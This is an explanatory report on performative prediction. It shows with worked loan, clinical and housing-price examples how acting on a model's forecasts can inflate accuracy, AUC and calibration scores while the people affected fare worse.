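# Validation metrics inflated by a model's own decisions

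## What a validation score measures before and after a model is put to use

A validation score measures how closely a predictive model's forecasts matched what happened. Banks, hospitals and school districts use such scores to choose a model and later to check that it still works. The calculation is the same both times, but the data differ. Once people act on a model's predictions, their actions affect some of the recorded outcomes, so the score no longer measures forecasting skill alone. It can rise even if the forecasts are no better or the people concerned fare worse. It can also fall because a good forecast led someone to prevent the predicted outcome.

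### The scores, worked on ten loans

An outcome, or label, is the recorded result of a case, such as whether a borrower defaulted or a patient survived. A test set is a group of recorded cases that developers keep out of training and use only for scoring. In a small invented test set of borrowers, the model estimates each person's chance of default, and the bank flags anyone at 50% or above.

| Borrower | Predicted chance of default | Flagged | Outcome |
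|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | yes | default |
| 2 | 90% | yes | default |
| 3 | 80% | yes | repaid |
| 4 | 75% | yes | default |
| 5 | 60% | yes | repaid |
| 6 | 30% | no | default |
| 7 | 25% | no | repaid |
| 8 | 20% | no | repaid |
| 9 | 15% | no | repaid |
| 10 | 10% | no | repaid |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which flag and outcome agree, here 7 of 10. Precision (called "positive predictive value" in medicine) is the share of flagged cases that turn out positive, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of all positive cases that the model flagged, here 3 of 4, because it missed borrower 6.

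The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the 50% cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Four defaulters and six repayers make 24 pairs, and the defaulter has the higher predicted risk in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The five flagged borrowers had an average predicted risk of 80%, but 60% of them defaulted, so the model overstates risk for this group. For the other five, both figures are 20%. A model can rank cases well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability in a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC.

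Mean squared error is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). When the forecasts are probabilities, it is called the Brier score. For the ten loans it is 0.17, where zero is perfect. R² compares that error with the error from forecasting the overall default rate for every borrower. Forecasting 40% for all ten borrowers gives an error of 0.24, so R² is 1 − 0.17/0.24, or 0.29. Both formulas also apply to numerical forecasts such as prices, where R² is the share of the variation that the forecasts account for.

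### The assumption underneath

All of these calculations take the outcome column as given. They assume that borrower 3, who repaid, would have repaid whatever the model had predicted. That is trivially true for a test set from before anyone used the model. Until recently, machine learning theory made a general version of this assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the theory's standard picture as a data-generating process "impervious to any model's predictions".

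People may take umbrellas because of a rain forecast, but the forecast doesn't change whether it rains. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Robert Merton, 1948) gives the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction disturbs. A forecast of storm deaths can change the outcome, since warnings make people leave, and so can a prediction of loan default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with a bank that estimates an applicant has an elevated risk of default and sets a high interest rate, which itself makes default more likely.

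Applied to the ten loans, the sequence runs as follows.

1. The model predicts an 80% chance that borrower 3 will default.
2. A loan officer acts on the figure and charges borrower 3 a higher rate.
3. Borrower 3 cannot keep up the larger instalments, and the bank records a default.
4. An analyst scores the model on the new records, where borrower 3 now counts as a correct flag.
5. The data team retrains the model on those records, in which people like borrower 3 look riskier than before, and the next round of predictions starts from there.

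Suppose nothing else changes. The forecasts are the same ten numbers, and one outcome out of ten is different.

| | Without the model | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.96 |
| Flagged borrowers: predicted and actual default rate | 80%, 60% | 80%, 80% |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| R² | 0.29 | 0.56 |
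| Number of defaults | 4 | 5 |

Every score, including calibration, improves when one more person defaults. Using only ten cases exaggerates the effect of a single changed outcome, and the starting model overstated risk, so additional defaults could bring outcomes closer to its predictions.

### Performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues put the problem into the notation that machine learning uses for error. Let Z be a case (its features and its outcome), θ the model's parameters, and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss, for instance the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Ordinary risk is the expected loss on a fixed distribution of cases, D:

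Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D.

Performative risk is the expected loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about once in use, D(θ):

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The only change is that θ now appears twice, and it has a large consequence. If φ is whatever model or practice produced the current data, then, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

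The first term is the model's error under current conditions, which a developer lowers by forecasting better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this learning. The bracketed term is the change in error from moving the outcomes, which they call steering. In the loan example, the learning term is 0.17 and the steering term is −0.06, but the bank's analyst sees only their sum, 0.11.

A model that forecasts better can even score worse than one that steers outcomes better. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a coin whose bias partly follows the forecast. Each toss has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, while the real chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε sets how far the coin follows the forecast. They show that repeated retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The figures below are for tosses with X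 = +1, with μ and ε both set to 0.2. A neutral 50% forecast stands in for having no model, and under it the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

| Forecast of heads | Chance of heads after the forecast | Error on recorded tosses | Error on no-model tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true of the no-model coin) | 74% | 0.194 | 0.210 |
| 75% (where retraining settles) | 75% | 0.188 | 0.213 |
| 83% (lowest recorded error) | 77% | 0.183 | 0.228 |

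The two error columns rank the forecasts in opposite orders. The 83% forecast is wrong about the coin both before and after the announcement, yet it has the lowest recorded error because announcing it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like the 75% one performatively stable, meaning that no other model in the class does better on the data this forecast produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers. New data never contradict the model, even though a better one may exist.

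A model can also be well calibrated and still predict poorly once it is in use. Suppose each person's chance of an outcome always equals the forecast they are given. A model that forecasts 50% for everybody is then perfectly calibrated but explains none of the variation in outcomes, although forecasts of 0% and 100% would have come true every time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that a predictor can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the highest possible performative risk.

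In most of the cases relevant here, predictions change outcomes but not the features of the case. A pupil's predicted chance of graduating may affect whether the pupil graduates, but not last year's test marks. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) names this narrower situation outcome performativity and defines the chance of the outcome as a function p∗(x, ŷ) of the case x and the prediction or decision ŷ made about it. If p∗(x, ŷ) is the same for every ŷ, predictions have no effect and the ordinary scores measure what they appear to measure. Otherwise the chance depends on the prediction, and the record holds only the result that followed the prediction actually made. The bank's files therefore don't show what Borrower 3's prospects would have been without the flag. The definition doesn't cover applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better prediction,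 though the general map D(θ) does.

### Skill, recorded score and benefit

The rest of this report distinguishes three quantities. The first is the score on recorded outcomes, which is what a bank's monitoring screen shows. In the loan example, it was a precision of 0.80. The second is the score on no-model outcomes, meaning what would have happened in the same cases had the model not been used. This is forecasting skill in the usual sense, and the precision there was 0.60. The third is the model's effect on people, measured in outcomes such as defaults, deaths or dropouts. In that example, there were five defaults with the model and would have been four without it.

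Acting on a model's predictions can also lower its validation score. If the bank instead offers easier terms to the same five flagged borrowers, and borrowers 2 and 4 repay as a result, defaults fall from four to two and precision falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Kim and Perdomo describe this effect in early-warning systems in American schools, where a correct warning looks mistaken if the student then gets help that works.

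Van Calster and colleagues warn that good discrimination and calibration cannot show whether a model should be used. They recommend adding net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how much harm a false positive does. This is sound advice for data the model has not influenced, but net benefit fails like the other metrics once the model has influenced the data. At a 50% threshold, where false positives have a weight of one, net benefit in the loan example rises from (3 − 2)/10 to (4 − 1)/10 when the fifth borrower defaults. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises.

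One objection is that nobody can observe no-model outcomes once the model is running. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) therefore argues that people should judge a model by its effects, compared with an organisation's current practice. The objection holds for a single borrower, but a bank can estimate no-model outcomes for borrowers in general by deciding some randomly chosen applications without the model and seeing what happens to them. The disagreement is also smaller if "no model" means the bank's practice before it had one, as it usually does in this sort of comparison.

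Using a model can change the recorded data in four ways. A prediction can move the outcome closer to what was predicted, as happened with borrower 3. It can lead someone to prevent the predicted outcome, as when a school helps a pupil the model marked as likely to drop out. It can determine whose outcomes are observed, as when a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Finally, the label can be a copy of the model's own answer, as when a reviewer accepts its suggestion and that is recorded as fact.

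### Where the idea came from

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so could not be relied on. Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, illustrating it with a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will. He also warned that the outcome would be mistaken for validation, since "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. He called the opposite case, a prediction that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true, a "suicidal prophecy". The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists later rediscoveries under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

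In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered Morgenstern by showing that public prediction is possible in principle. If the outcome is a continuous function R of the published forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, the graph of R must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point comes true. The argument doesn't show that this outcome is good, or that it would have happened if no forecast had been published.

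Machine learning engineers encountered the problem as a difficulty in maintaining their systems. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google distinguished direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the choice of its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems affect each other through the world, as the trading models of two investment firms might. They warned that loops that build up gradually are harder to detect, and suggested randomising some decisions or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. The 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues made the problem a field of study with definitions and theorems.

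That field has grown quickly, mostly on the mathematical side. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis dated the end of December 2025, covers 84 works. Much of the survey concerns algorithms that find stable or optimal models. Its list of risks includes a short entry on misleadingly inflated metrics that cites a single work. How strong the effect is in any given deployment is usually an open question. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), a November paper on how to compute trustworthy confidence intervals under feedback, notes that the strength of feedback in applications is generally unknown. Its own diagnostics indicated relatively mild feedback in both practical settings it examined, and strong feedback in a simulation designed to have it.

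## Predictions that cause the outcome they forecast

The bank in the loan example made borrower 3 default by charging more. Doctors can also bring about a predicted death by following a rule that many would call humane, which is to spare patients a burdensome treatment when they will probably die soon anyway. If the treatment was helping, more of those patients die, and the model that predicted their deaths scores better than before.

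### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

The fullest analysis of this problem is by van Amsterdam and colleagues (*Patterns*, 2025). They begin with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise using it less, and the centre decides to treat only the patients expected to live longest, for whom the side effects seem worth bearing. Researchers use the centre's old records to fit a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours, which are more aggressive, get a lower predicted chance of survival, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, slow-growing tumours do not respond at all, so the centre now treats only patients whom the treatment does not help.

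The paper gives no survival rates, so suppose the centre sees 100 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, 30% of the fast-growing group do. The model predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%, and the centre treats any prediction of 50% or less as "will die".

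| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing (of 50) | 35 | 35 |
| Survivors, fast-growing (of 50) | 25 | 15 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Precision of "will die" | 50% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Ten more patients die, and all three scores go up. The AUC compares pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, and because the model gives only two predictions, many pairs tie and count half. With everyone treated, 60 survivors and 40 deaths make 2,400 pairs. The survivor had the higher predicted chance of survival in 875 of them (35 × 25), and 1,150 are ties, so the AUC is (875 + 575)/2,400, or 0.604. After the change, 50 survivors and 50 deaths make 2,500 pairs, of which 1,225 are in the right order and 1,050 are ties, so the AUC is (1,225 + 525)/2,500, or 0.70. For a model with two predictions, as van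 Amsterdam and colleagues note, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, the share of negative cases that the model correctly left unflagged.

The centre could have met its original aim by treating only the fast-growing tumours, the opposite of what it did. This would have halved the number of treatments and kept survival at 60%. The AUC would have stayed at 0.60, so an analyst comparing the two policies by AUC would have chosen the one that caused ten deaths.

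Doctors treating small-cell lung cancer use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid over-treating patients who are likely to do badly. Whether this harms those patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped them, which a prognostic score doesn't measure.

### When harm and a rising score go together

In the general version, a model f gives each patient a predicted probability f(x) of some outcome, and doctors treat the patient if f(x) is above a threshold λ. The patient's one recorded feature, x, takes two values, such as slow and fast. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Writing π₀ for that old policy and π_f for the new one, van Amsterdam and colleagues define two properties:

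- The pair (f, λ) is self-fulfilling if AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀), meaning that the model's AUC on data from after deployment is at least as high as on data from before.
- The model is harmful to a group of patients if that group's outcomes are worse under π_f than under π₀.

"Self-fulfilling" here describes what happens to a score. It is looser than the everyday sense, since a model that changes nothing also qualifies.

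Because the old policy was uniform and the new one is not, exactly one of the two groups gets different treatment after deployment, and the other group's outcomes stay as they were. The AUC then follows the gap between the groups. If w is one group's share of the patients, s₁ the survival rate of the group with better predicted prospects, s₂ that of the other group, and S overall survival, the average of sensitivity and specificity works out as

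AUC = 1/2 + w(1 − w)(s₁ − s₂) / [2S(1 − S)].

For the cancer centre, the AUC is 1/2 + 0.05/0.48 before and 1/2 + 0.10/0.50 after. The denominator also changes, but the paper includes a proof that the AUC always rises when the gap widens and falls when it narrows.

When the outcome is good, such as survival, and the treatment helps at least one group and harms neither, every model used to direct treatment to patients with better prospects is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if doctors previously treated everyone and the treatment was helping the group that no longer receives it. If they previously treated no one, using the model extends treatment to the patients with better prospects, and the AUC rises because those patients do even better. These results do not depend on the model's initial accuracy. A high AUC on old records, even those from other hospitals, does not guarantee that the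 new policy will help.

When a model predicts a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and doctors treat the people at high risk, harm and a rising AUC go together only if the treatment leaves that group worse off than no treatment would. This is rarer than harm from withholding treatment, because most treatments reach patients only after a trial has shown an average benefit, although a treatment can help on average and still hurt some patients. The danger is therefore greatest where doctors withhold a treatment because it is scarce, burdensome or apparently futile.

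The eight possible cases make a table for reading a change in AUC after the fact.

| Predicted outcome | Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | AUC after deployment | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (survival) | those likely to do well | everyone | up | harm |
| Good (survival) | those likely to do well | everyone | down | benefit |
| Good (survival) | those likely to do well | no one | up | benefit |
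| Good (survival) | those likely to do well | no one | down | harm |
| Bad (heart attack) | those at high risk | everyone | up | benefit |
| Bad (heart attack) | those at high risk | everyone | down | harm |
| Bad (heart attack) | those at high risk | no one | up | harm |
| Bad (heart attack) | those at high risk | no one | down | benefit |

The cancer centre is in the top row. The bottom row covers models that look worse because treatment worked. A rise in AUC accompanies harm in two rows and benefit in two, so an analyst who knows only that the AUC rose can't tell whether patients were harmed or helped.

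The table has limited use. It assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that only one group's outcomes change, and under those assumptions any harm to that group also worsens the average outcome. Comparing survival before and after, 60% against 50%, would have revealed the cancer centre's mistake directly. The table mainly helps when a hospital has published its AUCs and little else. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors offer it as a way to look for past harm. For new models, they prefer trials that randomise which caregivers have access to the model.

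Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated how large the effect can be by computing the AUC before and after deployment for about 4,600 combinations of invented settings. One group made up 20% or 50% of the patients, and its odds of the outcome were between 1.1 and 2.5 times the other group's. The treatment multiplied or divided the odds by at most 2.5, and its effect could differ between the groups by a similar factor. All the results agreed with the table, and in some of the harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

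One setting from that grid has two equal groups and a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds of survival by 2.5. Without treatment, 38% of the worse-off group would survive, and the other group's odds of survival would be 2.5 times as high. If doctors switch from treating everyone to treating only the group with better prospects, overall survival falls from 70% to 58% while the AUC rises from 0.61 to 0.71. The treatment improves both groups' odds by the same factor, so the harm doesn't depend on the unusual biology of the radiotherapy example. These results are calculated, and the paper contains no patient data.

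### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have caught the problem at the cancer centre, at least at first. The model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, and 30% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records and doctors then use it to treat some patients and not others. It remains calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect. The reason is that the change in a group's outcome rate is a product:

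[π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [p(Y₁ = 1 | x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | x)].

The left factor is the change in treatment and the right factor is the treatment's effect, where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. If a model matched the outcome rate both before and after deployment, the rate did not change, so one factor must be zero. For fast-growing tumours the product is −1 × 0.20, which gives the fall of 20 percentage points. The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it did not affect the outcome.

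This makes lost calibration a sign that a model has affected patients. But a team that treats the mismatch as a forecasting error will recalibrate the model, which at the cancer centre means changing 50% to 30%. The new figure matches the outcomes, so the model passes every later calibration check while the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy. The theorem also assumes that the model was well calibrated to begin with, and the lending model was not, so good calibration after deployment isn't reassuring by itself.

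### Testing the assumptions

The results apply to a single feature with two values and an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one. The table stops working in some simple examples of richer cases, which the paper leaves to future work.

Suppose a hospital used to treat all of its 100 patients. Survival was 80% among the 20 with good prospects, 70% among the 20 with middling prospects and 20% among the 60 with poor prospects. A model ranks the three groups correctly, and doctors now treat only the 20 with good prospects. The treatment never had any effect on the 60 with poor prospects, but survival among the middling patients falls to 40%, so six more people die. The middling patients' outcomes are now closer to those of the 60 ranked below them, and the AUC drops from 0.78 to 0.74. According to the table, a fall in AUC after universal treatment means benefit, but here it came with six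 more deaths.

Earlier practice is rarely uniform either, since doctors were judging patients' prospects before they had a model. Suppose doctors treated half the patients in each of two equal groups, and 60% of group A and 45% of group B survived. After adopting a model, they move all the treatment to group A. If treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival in group A and 10 in group B, overall survival rises from 52.5% to 55%. If it adds 10 in group A and 20 in group B, overall survival falls to 50%. In both cases the AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.65.

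The calibration theorem needs a similar qualification, because its proof relies on each predicted probability being given to only one kind of patient. A model might predict a 50% chance of survival for two equally common kinds of patient, where treatment raises the first kind's chance from 40% to 60% and lowers the second's from 60% to 40%. Stopping treatment for all of them leaves average survival at 50% and the model calibrated, although every patient's chance of survival has changed by 20 points.

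These counterexamples don't contradict the paper's main claim that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises. But they mean that in most hospitals nobody could infer harm or benefit from the AUC, even if they knew what doctors did before.

### Recalibrating on the deaths

A second hypothetical case follows the loop through several rounds. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, consider extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs are failing. ECMO uses a lot of resources and often causes complications, so the hospital in the example doesn't offer it to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. (Van Amsterdam is one of this paper's authors too, so it isn't an independent line of argument.)

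1. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant.
2. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital applies its rule. Patients like this one don't get ECMO, and they die.
3. Developers retrain the model on those records. For 2025 to 2030 it predicts a 0% chance.

On the new records the 0% forecast is perfectly calibrated. The original 9% may have been accurate for the care of its day, but the hospital can no longer find out whether it still is, because it has no recent transplant patients who received ECMO. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the technology might improve without anyone noticing the benefit for this group. The rule also assumes that the sickest patients gain least. They argue that this may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but that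 a stem-cell transplant patient might benefit from ECMO despite a high risk of death. The figures are illustrative, so they show how a forecast could become self-fulfilling but not how often or how fast this happens.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

Field evidence comes mainly from intensive care, where doctors withdraw life support after a forecast of a poor outcome. Most of this evidence is about clinical tests, such as reflexes, brain recordings and blood markers, rather than machine-learning models. The same scoring problem affects both, because doctors act on the forecast before they learn the outcome.

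Many people remain in a coma with brain damage after doctors restart their hearts. In the United States, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest and occurs in 40–80% of comatose survivors. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of severe brain injuries more generally, found that a poor neurological forecast is a central reason for withdrawal, which often comes within days of admission. The ethics paper *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old who dies after his doctors and family agree to stop treatment. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can find out.

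Suppose a test marks 100 patients as beyond recovery, but 10 of them would recover with full treatment. If all 100 receive full treatment, the test's measured precision is 90%. If doctors withdraw life support from a random half, about five of the ten die, and the measured precision rises to 95%. If they withdraw it from all 100, the measured precision is 100%.

Researchers can look for hidden errors by studying the same tests where doctors seldom withdraw life support. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, used a Korean registry in which doctors had withdrawn it from only 12 of 1,373 patients. They analysed 660 who were still unconscious on the fourth day, of whom 108 recovered well. In Germany, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without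 withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were comatose for at least three days, excluding anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome.

Each entry in the table shows how many of the recovered patients who had the test were false positives, meaning they had shown the supposedly hopeless sign.

| Sign of a poor outcome | Korea | Germany, within 7 days | Germany, within 14 days |
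|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 0 of 71 | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Highly abnormal brain waves (EEG) | 0 of 43 | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
| No brain response to nerve stimulation | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| High blood level of NSE, a marker of nerve damage | 3 of 56 (5%) | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
| Widespread brain swelling on a CT scan | 9 of 99 (9%) | not assessed | not assessed |

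The German study used a stricter cutoff for NSE (90 micrograms per litre, compared with 60 in Korea), which probably explains the difference in that row. The German figures also use each patient's last reading in the period. When Goetze and colleagues used the first reading instead, the 14-day error rates rose back to 18% for reflexes and 10% for EEG. Timing matters because most withdrawals happen between about the third and tenth day.

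A single sign can wrongly predict a poor outcome for someone who goes on to recover, and a hospital that withdrew support on one early sign would never see those errors. Combinations of signs were much more reliable. No Korean patient who recovered had shown any two of the signs together. In Germany, one patient who recovered had two in the first week, but none did by day 14. Youn and colleagues also tested the full European procedure, which requires at least two bad signs, and found no false positives. Earlier studies of a previous version, in places where doctors do withdraw support, had also found none. If withdrawal had been hiding many errors in the full procedure, some should have appeared in Korea. A few errors are still possible, since the Korean result is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

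The German study excluded patients whose life support was withdrawn early, which might have removed exactly the patients whose forecasts were wrong. Goetze and colleagues checked this by comparing the 39 excluded patients with the others. The excluded patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. Of the 30 excluded patients with complete data, 27 had a predicted probability of a poor outcome of at least 90%. One, aged 36, had a predicted probability of only 20% and lived for 90 days. The comparison is reassuring, but it assumes that the same test results imply the same chance of recovery with continued support in both groups, and outcomes after withdrawal cannot confirm that. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* adds a smaller piece of reassuring evidence.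 It describes patients who stayed on support despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries among them.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,431 deaths from a single-centre American registry. In 867 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor neurological forecast. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors may have held back treatment in those cases too. Groups of three or four specialists, from a panel of 38, estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive had full treatment continued.

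At least one reviewer put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 64% of the cases, and all of them did in 16%. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14% of the cases, and all of them did in 18 of the 1,431. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates, and those from the treating hospital were more pessimistic than the outsiders. Most of the original forecasts were therefore probably right, but scoring them on recorded deaths would count all of them as right. Some withdrawals of life support may also have come too early, since half of those made for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who did recover took 91 hours or longer to wake.

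### Brain haemorrhage

The same concern applies to bleeding inside the brain, where doctors often use a numerical score, which is closer to a predictive model than a reflex test is. The ICH (intracerebral haemorrhage) score combines a few facts about the patient and the bleed, and researchers have published the death rate for each value. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* that most deaths from this condition follow a decision to limit treatment. The published death rates therefore partly reflect how often doctors limited treatment.

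*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of delaying do-not-resuscitate orders. It followed 109 patients with severe bleeds whose doctors wrote no new orders for the first five days. The orders formally concern only resuscitation, but there is evidence that other care tends to decline after them. According to the review *Treatment of intracerebral hemorrhage*, 20.2% of the patients died within 30 days, compared with the 50% predicted by the ICH score. After 90 days, 29.9% had at most moderate disability.

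Differences in the patients or in the hospitals' general standard of care, rather than the prophecy, could account for part of that 30-point gap, because the study had no comparison group. A British hospital saw a similar pattern when it introduced a package of urgent treatments for brain haemorrhage. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021) reports that survival improved markedly and that a drop in do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours statistically accounted for the improvement. But the package also changed treatment, and patients who get early orders are usually sicker, so an observational study can't cleanly separate the effect of the forecast from these other effects.

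Some researchers have tried to remove this problem with the max-ICH score, a later version meant for patients who receive maximal treatment. Hwang and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the original and max-ICH scores and judged neither reliable enough to use alone when advising families about death within 30 days or disability after three months. They advise doctors to wait at least 48 to 72 hours before making a forecast, except for the most devastated patients.

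## Numerical forecasts that pull outcomes toward themselves

The doctors in the last section used each forecast to decide whether to treat. A price forecast can change the outcome without any such decision, because people use the number itself. A homeowner who sees an online estimate of $440,000 may ask for more than she had planned, and a buyer who sees it may offer more. The home then sells for closer to the estimate, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

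### How following a forecast shrinks its error

Suppose a home would have sold for v if nobody had seen a forecast, and the published forecast is z. Reliance, written α, is the weight from 0 to 1 that buyers and sellers give the forecast when they settle the price. The sale price p is then

p = (1 − α)v + αz + ε,

where ε is noise, such as how many buyers happened to be looking that week. To score the forecast, an analyst compares it with the sale price:

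z − p = z − (1 − α)v − αz − ε = (1 − α)(z − v) − ε.

The forecast's true error is z − v, its distance from what would have happened without it. The recorded error is that figure multiplied by 1 − α, with some noise added. If the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the forecast's error, the mean squared error on the records is

(1 − α)² E[(z − v)²] + Var(ε).

Reliance changes neither z nor v, so none of the improvement comes from better forecasting. All of it is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering in their analysis of performative risk. The table leaves out the noise and shows one home that would have sold for $400,000 and has a forecast of $440,000.

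| Reliance (α) | Sale price | True error | Recorded error | Recorded squared error as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 100% |
| 0.15 | $406,000 | $40,000 | $34,000 | 72% |
| 0.5 | $420,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | 25% |
| 1 | $440,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 0% |

The formula holds even for a forecast with no skill. If a website published random numbers and everyone gave them a weight of one half, its recorded errors would halve.

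An analyst can't tell from sales records alone whether a forecast pulled sales toward itself. The same $34,000 error would appear if the forecast's error without any influence on sales was $34,000 and nobody relied on it, $40,000 with 15% reliance, or $68,000 with 50% reliance. Telling these cases apart requires measuring reliance (α) separately.

### Reliance that depends on the published error

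In practice α isn't fixed, because websites publish their error figures and a small error gives people a reason to trust the forecast. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, model a feedback loop in which reliance on the forecast lowers the published error and the lower error increases reliance. Their model is based on the American property website Zillow, which publishes an automatic valuation called the Zestimate.

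In the model, the website sorts homes into groups of similar ones and forecasts each home's price as the average of recent sales in its group. Sellers also have their own private valuations, whose errors have variance σe². They mix the forecast into these valuations with weight α. Buyers do something similar. Because everyone is now partly using the same number, they disagree less, so the noise in sale prices shrinks along with the forecast's recorded error. If σz² is the variance of the forecast's true error and σ̂z² is the variance that the website measures against sale prices, then

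σ̂z² = (1 − α)² (σz² + δσe²).

Here δ is the share of people's disagreement that remains after bargaining and is reflected in the sale price. In the simplest version of the model, δ is one sixth.

When nobody relies on the website's forecasts, the measured error is larger than the true error because it includes the noise in sale prices. As reliance grows, the factor (1 − α)² eventually reduces the measured error by more than the noise adds, which makes the website look more accurate than it is.

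Malik and Manzoor assume that people set their reliance by the usual rule for combining two uncertain estimates, which gives more weight to the one with the smaller error:

α = σe² / (σe² + σ̂z²).

This weight would be optimal if σ̂z² were the true error, but σ̂z² is the published error, which already depends on α.

In their example, homes cost about $1 million and sellers' valuations are typically off by $10,000 (σe). Before releasing its forecasts, the website measures a typical error of $20,000, which is a variance of 4σe². The website can't observe the true variance of 3.5σe², equivalent to a typical error of about $18,700.

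1. People see the $20,000 figure and give the forecasts a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.
2. Sale prices move toward the forecasts, and the measured variance falls by a factor of 0.8², from 4σe² to 2.56σe².
3. The forecasts look more accurate, so people raise the weight to 1/(1 + 2.56), or 0.28.
4. The measured variance falls again, and so on.

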